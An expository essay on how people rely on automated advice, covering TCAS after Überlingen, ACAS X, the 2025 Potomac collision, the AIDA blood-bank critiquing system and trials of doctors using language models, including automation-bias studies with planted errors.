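Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey a TCAS instruction whether a contrary order from a controller came before, during or after it. ICAO's procedures now tell pilots to follow the instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre against it. The exception matters because cockpits have other emergency warnings. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave priority to a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

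Pilots still have the final authority, but they now have to justify refusing to follow a collision warning. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a crew who do not respond to a warning take responsibility for keeping the aircraft safely apart.

The BFU also recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers' screens, so that controllers would not have to rely on a busy pilot's radio call. According to the FAA, version 7.1 of the TCAS software, whose standard dates from 2008, allows more reversals of instructions when two aircraft are climbing or descending together. The FAA cites Überlingen and a 2001 near-collision in Japan as reasons for this change. In both cases, pilots had manoeuvred against TCAS instructions.

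### What pilots do with the instructions

Pilots can respond incorrectly even when the rule is clear. One instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly. The article *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that European monitoring begun in 2000 found many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. These pilots may have misunderstood the instruction while trying to obey it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

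However, we can't work out how often pilots comply from "many cases" alone. Investigators would also need to know how many times crews heard the instruction and responded correctly. They would have to count slow or weak responses separately from opposite ones, since a crew that climbs too slowly still adds to the gap between the aircraft.

Pilots can also respond too strongly. The FAA's early studies found that an altitude change of less than 300 feet was enough to resolve 90% of conflicts. When airlines put the system into service, crews often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted controllers' plans for other aircraft. A later version of the software was designed to issue fewer instructions and reduce the size of these deviations.

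On certain approaches to parallel runways, aircraft fly close together on purpose, and TCAS alerts so often that pilots frequently disable its instructions in advance (Smith, 2013, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*). Telling pilots to be more obedient would not remove the cause, which is too many unnecessary alerts. The FAA and the airlines foresaw this problem in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they turned down several anti-collision devices that worked in staged tests but would have sounded too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports.

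### Why obedience is reasonable here

The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but pointed out that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The details of the accident support this. When TCAS gave its instructions, the Boeing was only about 50 feet below the Tupolev, so TCAS sent the Boeing down and the Tupolev up to keep their paths from crossing.

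No pilot could have seen a 50-foot difference in height from seven miles away at night. At that distance the Boeing would have looked the size of an object less than 2 millimetres long held at arm's length, and still only about 7 millimetres long eight seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had spotted it before the traffic alert, but could not judge its height or path by eye.

The controller also had worse information than TCAS. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right when it was to their left, and the captain apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

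Another reason to obey is that checking an instruction takes time. At a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, a crew that spends ten seconds checking loses 250 feet of separation, a large part of the 300 to 700 feet that TCAS is designed to achieve. Checking the instruction as carefully as a fire warning could use up most of the safety margin.

TCAS could be tested thoroughly because it only has to decide whether an aircraft should climb, descend or limit its vertical speed. Developers could therefore run millions of simulated encounters. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded its output. Five years later the airline's pilots flew about 1,200 hours with the display visible and could act on its instructions. United and Northwest then flew more than 4,500 hours between them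 with near-final equipment.

The FAA's safety study estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90%. TCAS itself would cause some of the remaining ones, for example because the other aircraft had reported the wrong altitude or manoeuvred unexpectedly. Pilots would do better to override wrong instructions if they could recognise them, but that would usually require information about the other aircraft's height and movement that they lack.

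The estimate also depends on pilots responding as the designers expected. If crews override the system whenever they have a plausible alternative, they lose some of the protection that justified trusting it. They also become less predictable to the crew of the other aircraft, who have only a few seconds to respond and can't easily find out what the first crew is doing.

### Choosing the least costly action

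TCAS projects each aircraft's path forward and applies rules that its designers wrote and adjusted over many years. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that this is difficult because sensors give imperfect positions and speeds, and because pilots respond differently. The successor, ACAS X, uses probabilities to account for both.

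ACAS X's developers assign a penalty to each bad outcome, including unnecessary alerts. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For every combination of positions, speeds and possible actions, it adds the action's immediate penalty to the average penalty for what might happen next, assuming the best choices from then on, and stores the result in a large table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, looks up the total for each action and selects the action with the lowest.

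Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a near-collision and 10 points to giving the crew an instruction. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.5% without an instruction and 0.1% with one, the average penalty is 5 points without an instruction and 10 + 1 = 11 with one, so the system doesn't give one. A few seconds later, the chances might be 4% and 0.2%. The average penalties are then 40 and 12 points, so the system gives an instruction.

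The sensors may not show which of these two situations the aircraft are in. If there is a 70% chance of the safer one and a 30% chance of the more dangerous one, the average penalty for silence is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.5 points. The average penalty for an instruction is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.3 points. ACAS X therefore gives the instruction even though the aircraft are probably in the safer situation. The flight-planning program that treated its weather forecast as certain could not allow for error in this way.

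ACAS X keeps probabilities and penalties separate, which MYCIN's certainty factors did not, so engineers can raise the penalty for an unnecessary alert without lowering the estimated probability of a collision. But its table of numbers gives a pilot or an investigator no reasons to examine, whereas MYCIN could print the rules it had used.

Fewer unnecessary alerts would be a major benefit, given how pilots behave on parallel approaches. *ACAS X*, a page from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes billions of hours of simulated flight and "dramatically reduced nuisance alerting", but it gives no percentage, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Simulations also can't show whether real crews would obey the remaining instructions more readily. Finding that out would require monitoring in ordinary service.

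### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), finds that the jet's TCAS worked as designed. The system gave the crew a traffic alert but no instruction, because the jet was too low.

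The designers suppress instructions near the ground because there is little room to descend and because aircraft around an airport are often close together. On the Tupolev's version of TCAS, the instructions stopped below 900 feet during a descent. A rule that crews must obey the system can't help them when it gives no instructions. In the NTSB's view, the jet's crew did not know how serious the conflict was. They did not see the helicopter until about one second before the collision.

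Air traffic control was relying on the helicopter's crew to keep clear of the jet by sight. The instructor pilot twice reported seeing the jet, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. Several aircraft were approaching with the city lights behind them, and because of poor radio reception, the crew did not learn that this jet was heading for a different runway. Their tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the audio alert.

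The NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway approach and had not acted on warnings about it, and on an air traffic system that relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It considered the limits of the warning equipment a contributing factor.

Investigators then simulated the accident with newer equipment. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, would have alerted the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. When they also lowered the height at which ACAS Xa stops giving instructions, the crew received an instruction and the risk of a collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still under development, cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half without any change to the jet's height limits, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines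 Flight 5342* (2026), slides from the board's meeting.

*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the US pilots' union ALPA, reports that the NTSB has recommended ACAS X for both new and existing aircraft. The simulations make a good case for this, but they reproduce only one accident, in which an instruction was badly needed. Before lowering the height limit everywhere, regulators would also need to know how often crews would be told to climb away during safe landings. If that happened often, pilots might switch the instructions off, as they already do on some parallel approaches.

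## A blood-bank program that checks the user's reasoning

TCAS leaves a pilot only seconds to act and no good way to check its instruction. A technologist in a hospital blood bank has more time and can check a program's advice against the test results in front of her. In the 1990s a team at Ohio State University, including Philip Smith of the flight-planning study, built the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) for this work. They used it to compare having the program do part of the technologist's work with having it look for mistakes while she did all the work herself.

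Red blood cells carry antigens, molecules on their surface that differ from person to person. People who have had a transfusion or a pregnancy sometimes make antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If they later receive blood with one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the transfused cells, which is occasionally fatal. The laboratory therefore has to identify a patient's antibodies before it can choose safe blood.

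### Ruling out antibodies with test cells

The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with test cells whose antigens are already known, and looks for clumping. A real panel has about ten cells and many antigens. This invented one has four of each:

| Test cell | K | E | Fya | Jka | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | clumps |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no reaction |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | no reaction |
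| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | clumps |

Cell 2 carries Fya and did not clump, so the patient probably has no antibody against Fya (anti-Fya). Cell 3 rules out anti-Jka in the same way. Anti-K fits all four results, because both cells with K clumped and both cells without it did not.

A technologist in a hurry might stop there and order blood without K. But the only cell with E is cell 4, which anti-K would have made clump anyway, so anti-K could be masking anti-E, and the panel can't show whether the patient has both. To find out, she has to test another cell that has E but not K. If it clumps, the patient almost certainly has both antibodies, and blood chosen only because it lacks K could still harm him.

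A cell that doesn't react can mislead too. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a student who rules out anti-s using a cell that carries both s and a related antigen, S. Such a cell may react weakly or not at all even when anti-s is present, so it is safer to use one that carries s without S. Some tests treat the cells with enzymes, which destroy the reactions of anti-Fya, so a lack of clumping in those tests is not evidence against anti-Fya.

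Test conditions can also help separate two antibodies. In another of their cases, the patient had anti-Lea and anti-Fya. Anti-Lea reacts best at room temperature or below and still reacts with enzyme-treated cells. Anti-Fya appeared only later in the test, after the addition of a reagent that makes antibody-coated cells clump. A technologist who looked only at which cells had clumped, and not at when, would have found the two antibodies much harder to tell apart.

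Antibody identification is still less consistent than other blood-bank tests. *Systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of concordance and accuracy* compared commercial test systems and found nearly 100% agreement on blood groups and on whether any antibody was present. Agreement on which antibody it was ranged from 71% to 98%, depending on the pair of systems. Experts attribute this partly to differences in the test cells and in the skill of laboratory staff. *Alloantibody Identification*, a practical guide, recommends using a flow chart to reduce trivial errors and a specialist laboratory for some complex cases.

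Most procedural errors don't lead to a wrong answer. Reviewers checked 1,057 identifications from a single year around 1990 and found 41 procedural errors but no misidentified antibodies. In 25 of the 41, the technologist had chosen the wrong cells for ruling out candidate antibodies. Choosing these cells was an obvious step for a computer to check.

### Doing the work or criticising it

A critiquing system, or critic, lets the user work first and then flags likely errors. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a Canadian defence research report, Irandoust (2006) notes that an ordinary expert system needs only a description of the problem, while a critic also takes the user's partial or final solution and comments on it.

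According to Irandoust, this has two advantages. The user does not have to accept or reject a solution that she had no part in producing and may not fully understand. A critic can also be useful with incomplete knowledge. A program with only the rule about cells with both S and s could not identify any antibody, but it could still catch the student's mistake.

The team first compared two versions of the program in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe them in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a paper from the 1990s that its journal later put online. The first version completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked, while the second left the whole analysis to her and criticised it as she worked. The first version led to 29% more errors than the second.

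A technologist can make such errors by relying on the program in a case it can't handle. Suppose a patient's antibody is so weak that some cells carrying the matching antigen don't clump. A program that follows the normal rule will cross that antibody off the list. A technologist who asked for the finished list might never look at the individual reactions, where she would have seen that they were all unusually faint. The pilots who received a finished route in the flight-planning study skipped a similar step.

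The pilot study had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether the automatic version was worse than no help. It does show that two programs for the same task can have quite different effects on users' errors.

### What the critic looked for

A program can criticise someone's reasoning only if it has some record of it. The Ohio State team obtained that record by putting the technologist's paperwork on the screen. She used colours to mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed. The marks carried over from one set of results to the next, so she didn't have to keep notes, and the program could compare every mark with its own model of how an expert would proceed.

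The critic checked for five kinds of error:

- **A wrong rule-out**, such as crossing off anti-Fya because an enzyme-treated cell did not react.
- **A missed rule-out**, when the results were enough to exclude an antibody but the technologist had left it on the list.
- **A skipped step**, such as failing to test for a second antibody that the first could be masking.
- **An answer that clashed with the data.** For example, anti-K would be unlikely to produce strong reactions only in the first stage of the test, immediately after mixing.
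- **An answer that was improbable before any testing.** Anti-C by itself is rare in a patient whose blood is Rh-negative.

The last two checks concern the two parts of Bayes' rule, the probability of the evidence given the answer and the prior probability of the answer. They can catch a mistake even when each step looked reasonable. Miller and colleagues quote an expert who called implausible answers "unicorns" and advised anyone who found one to go back and look more closely. Rare antibodies do exist, so an implausible answer can be correct, and the right response is to check again rather than simply pick a more common one.

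In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) then compared technologists using the critic with a control group who had no decision support. Both groups worked through four cases. In three, nobody with the critic gave a wrong final answer. Across all four, a difference in misdiagnosis as large as the one the team found would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

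The fourth case was the most interesting because the program's knowledge was not fully adequate for it. The technologists with the critic still tended to do better than the control group, but Guerlain and colleagues call this only a trend, so the difference may have been due to chance. It is safer to say that they found no sign that the critic made performance on this case worse. They contrast this with the difficulty people usually have recovering from a partly automated program's faulty reasoning.

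Four cases are very few, and investigators choose test cases to be hard. The reviewers found no misidentifications in the year of routine work they checked, so a critic would have had none to prevent. The study also compared having the critic only with having no critic. Because a paper form produced about half the improvement in the Leeds trials, a third group with a good printed checklist would be desirable, especially since a checklist might catch two of the five problems the critic checks for (missed rule-outs and skipped steps).

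A related experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the comments. The team turned AIDA into a teaching program, the Transfusion Medicine Tutor. Fifteen students whose instructor taught with the tutor went from 0% correct on a first case to 87% on later ones. Another fifteen used the same program with its tutoring functions switched off and improved by 20%. Little of the gain therefore came from the screen and its coloured marks, though some may have come from the instructor.

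### Why it helps to go first

Guerlain and colleagues argue that a critic lets the technologist and the program check each other. The program can look for errors in her reasoning, and she has a basis for judging the program's because she has just done the analysis herself. Someone who is given a finished answer has to do that analysis afterwards, when already having an answer gives her a reason to skip it.

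The form of the objection matters as much as its timing. The tutor's response to the student who ruled out anti-s names one cell and one antigen and gives the reason. He can look along the row, see whether the cell carries both S and s, and decide within seconds whether the objection is right. A message such as "your answer is probably wrong", or an overall confidence score like those now attached to some language-model advice, gives him nothing so specific to check.

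The tutor comments while the student is still looking at the relevant results, which Miller and colleagues believe is far more effective than a summary at the end. When a student asks for the computer's interpretation of a set of results, the tutor puts arrows only beside the antibodies he hasn't marked correctly, so he doesn't have to read what he already knows.

### The price of being checked

With a critiquing program, the technologist still does the whole analysis herself and then reads the program's objections as well. A laboratory that wants to process more samples with the same staff would prefer a program that does the analysis automatically, and that might be the right choice for routine cases within the program's competence.

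Another drawback is that a critic's needless interruptions can easily outnumber its useful ones. Suppose a critic had checked those 1,057 identifications, caught all 25 errors in choosing cells, and objected wrongly to just 5% of the other 1,032. It would have made about 52 needless objections, or two for every useful one. Technologists might start dismissing objections unread, as people do with other alarms that are usually false. If an objection is specific, they can at least dismiss it quickly and for a good reason.

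People's reactions to the criticism also affect whether they use the program. Irandoust reports that some researchers think people may accept criticism more easily from a computer than from a colleague, because the computer's criticism stays private. But the same researchers warned that users can see it as interference.

The most serious weakness is that a critiquing program can't catch a user's mistake if its own rules contain the same mistake. If a technologist wrongly crosses the weak antibody off her list, she would get no warning, because the program's rule also excludes it. Worse, if she cautiously leaves it on the list, the program may report a missed rule-out and lead her to reverse a correct decision. If she has come to treat the absence of a warning as approval, she may also stop looking for errors that the program was never designed to find, which is another instance of the omission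 error. The checks for implausible answers help because they don't depend on the faulty rule, but they work only if the resulting answer looks odd.

### Advice after a first judgement

Many designers have since borrowed the idea of having users record their own judgement first, but their programs don't criticise the user's reasoning. They show the computer's answer, and users then decide whether to change their minds.

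In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional judgement before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. These radiologists also found the advice less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgement first did not make them slower.

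People can thus come to defend their first judgement. Making one protects them against commission errors but increases under-reliance, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the advice is right. AIDA's users also had a judgement to defend, but the program gave them a reason to change it and showed them where to look.

The protection is also incomplete. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but they also abandoned correct estimates after wrong advice, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

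Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, went further and gave no recommendation at all. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, then saw similar past cases, some with a fracture and some without, and gave a final diagnosis. The doctors, particularly the less experienced ones, thought the examples helped and became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve noticeably. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but more confidence without more accuracy is not clearly an improvement. Unlike AIDA's objections, the examples did not point to anything wrong with the doctor's first reading.

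### Making people pause

Another approach is to put an obstacle between the user and the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions that would lower the carbohydrate in a meal. Some saw the computer's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for it, ask for it, or make their own choice first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they faced one of these obstacles. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't.

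The second finding is awkward because the people who most need a pause may benefit least from it. A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. The reminder to "Verify" in Skitka's cockpit experiment may have failed for a similar reason.

In a blood bank, adding a 30-second pause to each of the 1,057 identifications would take just under nine hours a year. Even if the pauses prevented all 25 errors in choosing cells, that is about 21 minutes per error, which a laboratory might well accept. It matters more whether technologists would still be thinking during the pause after the first few hundred, and a single experimental session can't show that. A critic avoids this problem by interrupting only when it detects a possible error.

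### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explaining an AI's answers made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations produced no further gain.

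Doctors have not clearly done better. The news report *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a trial, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which 457 clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. They saw predictions from a sound model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

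| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Accuracy without any AI was 73.0%. The explanations neither increased the harm from biased predictions, as the previous experiment might suggest they would, nor significantly reduced it. If the figures without explanations are taken at face value, such a model stops being useful when about one prediction in five is biased, much like the aid in Skitka's experiment. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows where the model was sensitive to the image, but it doesn't give a clinician a claim to test.

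Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for the mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies with 731 people, most of them working on mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem. Explanations made little difference in a simple maze because people could easily check the answer without them. In a hard maze, people could see the error at once when a marked path ran through a wall.

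AIDA's objections pass that test, since checking whether one cell carries both S and s is far quicker than repeating the analysis. A designer can apply the test to any explanation before running a trial by timing how long a user takes to find a planted error with and without the explanation. If the two times are about the same, the explanation probably does little except make the advice look better supported.

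## Doctors working with language models

AIDA could identify the cell and the antigen behind each objection because its designers had written rules for one narrow task. A language model covers all of medicine, and a doctor can describe a patient to it in her own words. It can also generate a fluent argument for its answer, but it has no rule base that she can inspect. When a user typed WHY, MYCIN looked up the rule it was using, whereas a language model composes new text when a doctor asks why it suggested a diagnosis. That text may be medically sound without describing how the model reached its answer.

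*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two thirds of American doctors now use language models, often for second opinions.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to two groups (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, which evidently came from a set of 105 used to test four diagnostic programs in 1994. The cases were still unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

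For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with normal references | 74% |
| Doctors with normal references and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Access to the model raised doctors' scores by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but this estimate is rough (2 to 30) because it comes from only three runs through six cases.

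Part of the reason may be that the researchers gave GPT-4 the full text of each case with a carefully developed prompt, while the doctors wrote their own questions. Twenty-nine of the 50 doctors also had little practice, having used the model less than once a month or never. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

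The scoring may have favoured the model too. A doctor in a hurry may lose a point by leaving out a finding that seems obvious to her, while a language model readily fills in every box. The 16-point gap therefore does not directly measure a difference in correct diagnoses.

### Newer models and trained doctors

Later trials found larger benefits. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on how to manage a patient's care rather than on diagnosis. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case.

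A trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a much bigger effect. The 58 doctors who completed it had all taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% on diagnostic cases, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. This difference measures the model's effect for trained doctors, but because both groups had taken the course, we can't tell how much the training contributed. The doctors without the model also scored far lower than those in Goh's study, so they may have had more to gain, as at the Leeds hospitals. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it.

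Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American generalists. The cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resources they chose. Doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but these plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

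Some doctors did not use the model even when they could. Those who did had short conversations with it, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion GPT-5.4 made to what they had already written, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers in those conversations. So the doctors must have thought of useful things that the model did not mention.

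This doesn't mean that a doctor should add everything a model suggests. The scoring favoured long plans because it was strict about omissions and counted medical harm to the patient but not cost. Patients also have to attend every extra appointment and undergo every extra test.

### Planting errors in the advice

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how a language model's errors affect doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations whenever they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

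| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) after statistical adjustment and by 11.6 points before it. Both averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the unadjusted figure implies a drop of about 23 points on the other three. The doctors made commission errors despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

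*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, wrongly describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians". The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), shows that both groups had ChatGPT's recommendations.

The trial measures the harm of wrong advice, not the net effect of having the tool. Even the doctors who saw the planted errors were better off with ChatGPT if they would have scored 65% unaided, but worse off if they would have scored 80%. A good model would also give wrong advice in far fewer than half of cases, and its own mistakes might be easier or harder to notice than ones researchers invent.

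### A traffic light from three models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Their 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups saw planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

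According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 40 average 75, so the light is red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 60 average 87, so the light is orange, although one model's rating is much lower than the other two. A doctor who could see the separate ratings would know about the disagreement.

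The group with the signal scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95% interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9. This suggests that a warning can help if it varies with the advice, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's cockpit experiment, which appeared every time. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

The signal may also work less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters. It was likely to give planted errors low ratings because the researchers had written them, not the model. It may be much more confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models could share them. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave better advice than models from one company reviewing their own work, which is a reason to leave the adviser out of the panel.

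A model could also warn the doctor when it can't answer a question, but Wu and colleagues write that models can't reliably signal uncertainty or the limits of their knowledge. A model that seldom guesses may still answer fewer questions correctly than one that guesses often. Suppose one model can't answer 10 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 60% of those, while another can't answer 40 and guesses on 10%. The first gives six wrong answers and leaves four questions unanswered, while the second gives four wrong answers and leaves 36 unanswered. A hospital choosing between them needs to know how many questions each gets wrong and how many it leaves unanswered, preferably for the hospital's own kind of cases.

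### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

All these doctors worked on written cases. The best evidence from real clinics is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

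AI Consult works much like a critiquing system. The officer enters her notes as usual, and GPT-4o checks them in the background. A green light means it found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the example of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

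The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included symptoms that did not clear up, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. However, the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients saw an officer with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

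NPR reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures and adds that it was not statistically significant. The figure is an adjusted estimate, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial was big enough to detect only a large effect, such as a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

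The evidence for better decisions is stronger. When family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the figure for the treatment plan was similar. Officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the decisions. But an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same network also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*).

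The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice in the alerts fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

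This looks like large-scale under-reliance, and it may help explain why better advice did not clearly lead to healthier patients. The officers may sometimes have had good reasons that were not in the notes. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time, so an officer seeing five or six patients an hour might reasonably ignore some of them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that, in real clinics, the notes of specialists whose patients had first used a chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart from other specialists' notes. This is evidence that the specialists did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the notes would also look the same if they had ignored it.

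### Reviewing the basis of the advice

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which advice programs fall outside this regulation. Under US law, such a program must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and published guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to health professionals. Finally, its developer must intend it to let those professionals "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

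According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. Developers should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown.

The FDA also considers how much time the clinician has and how automated the software is, since someone in an emergency may have no chance to review the software's output. For example, it treats a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours more strictly than one that estimates long-term risk. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical, and lists AI among the subjects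 the guidance does not address.

One of the FDA's examples is a program resembling MYCIN that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if it meets the other conditions. But a language model usually offers citations rather than printing its rules as MYCIN could, and it is less clear how well citations help a doctor catch its mistakes.

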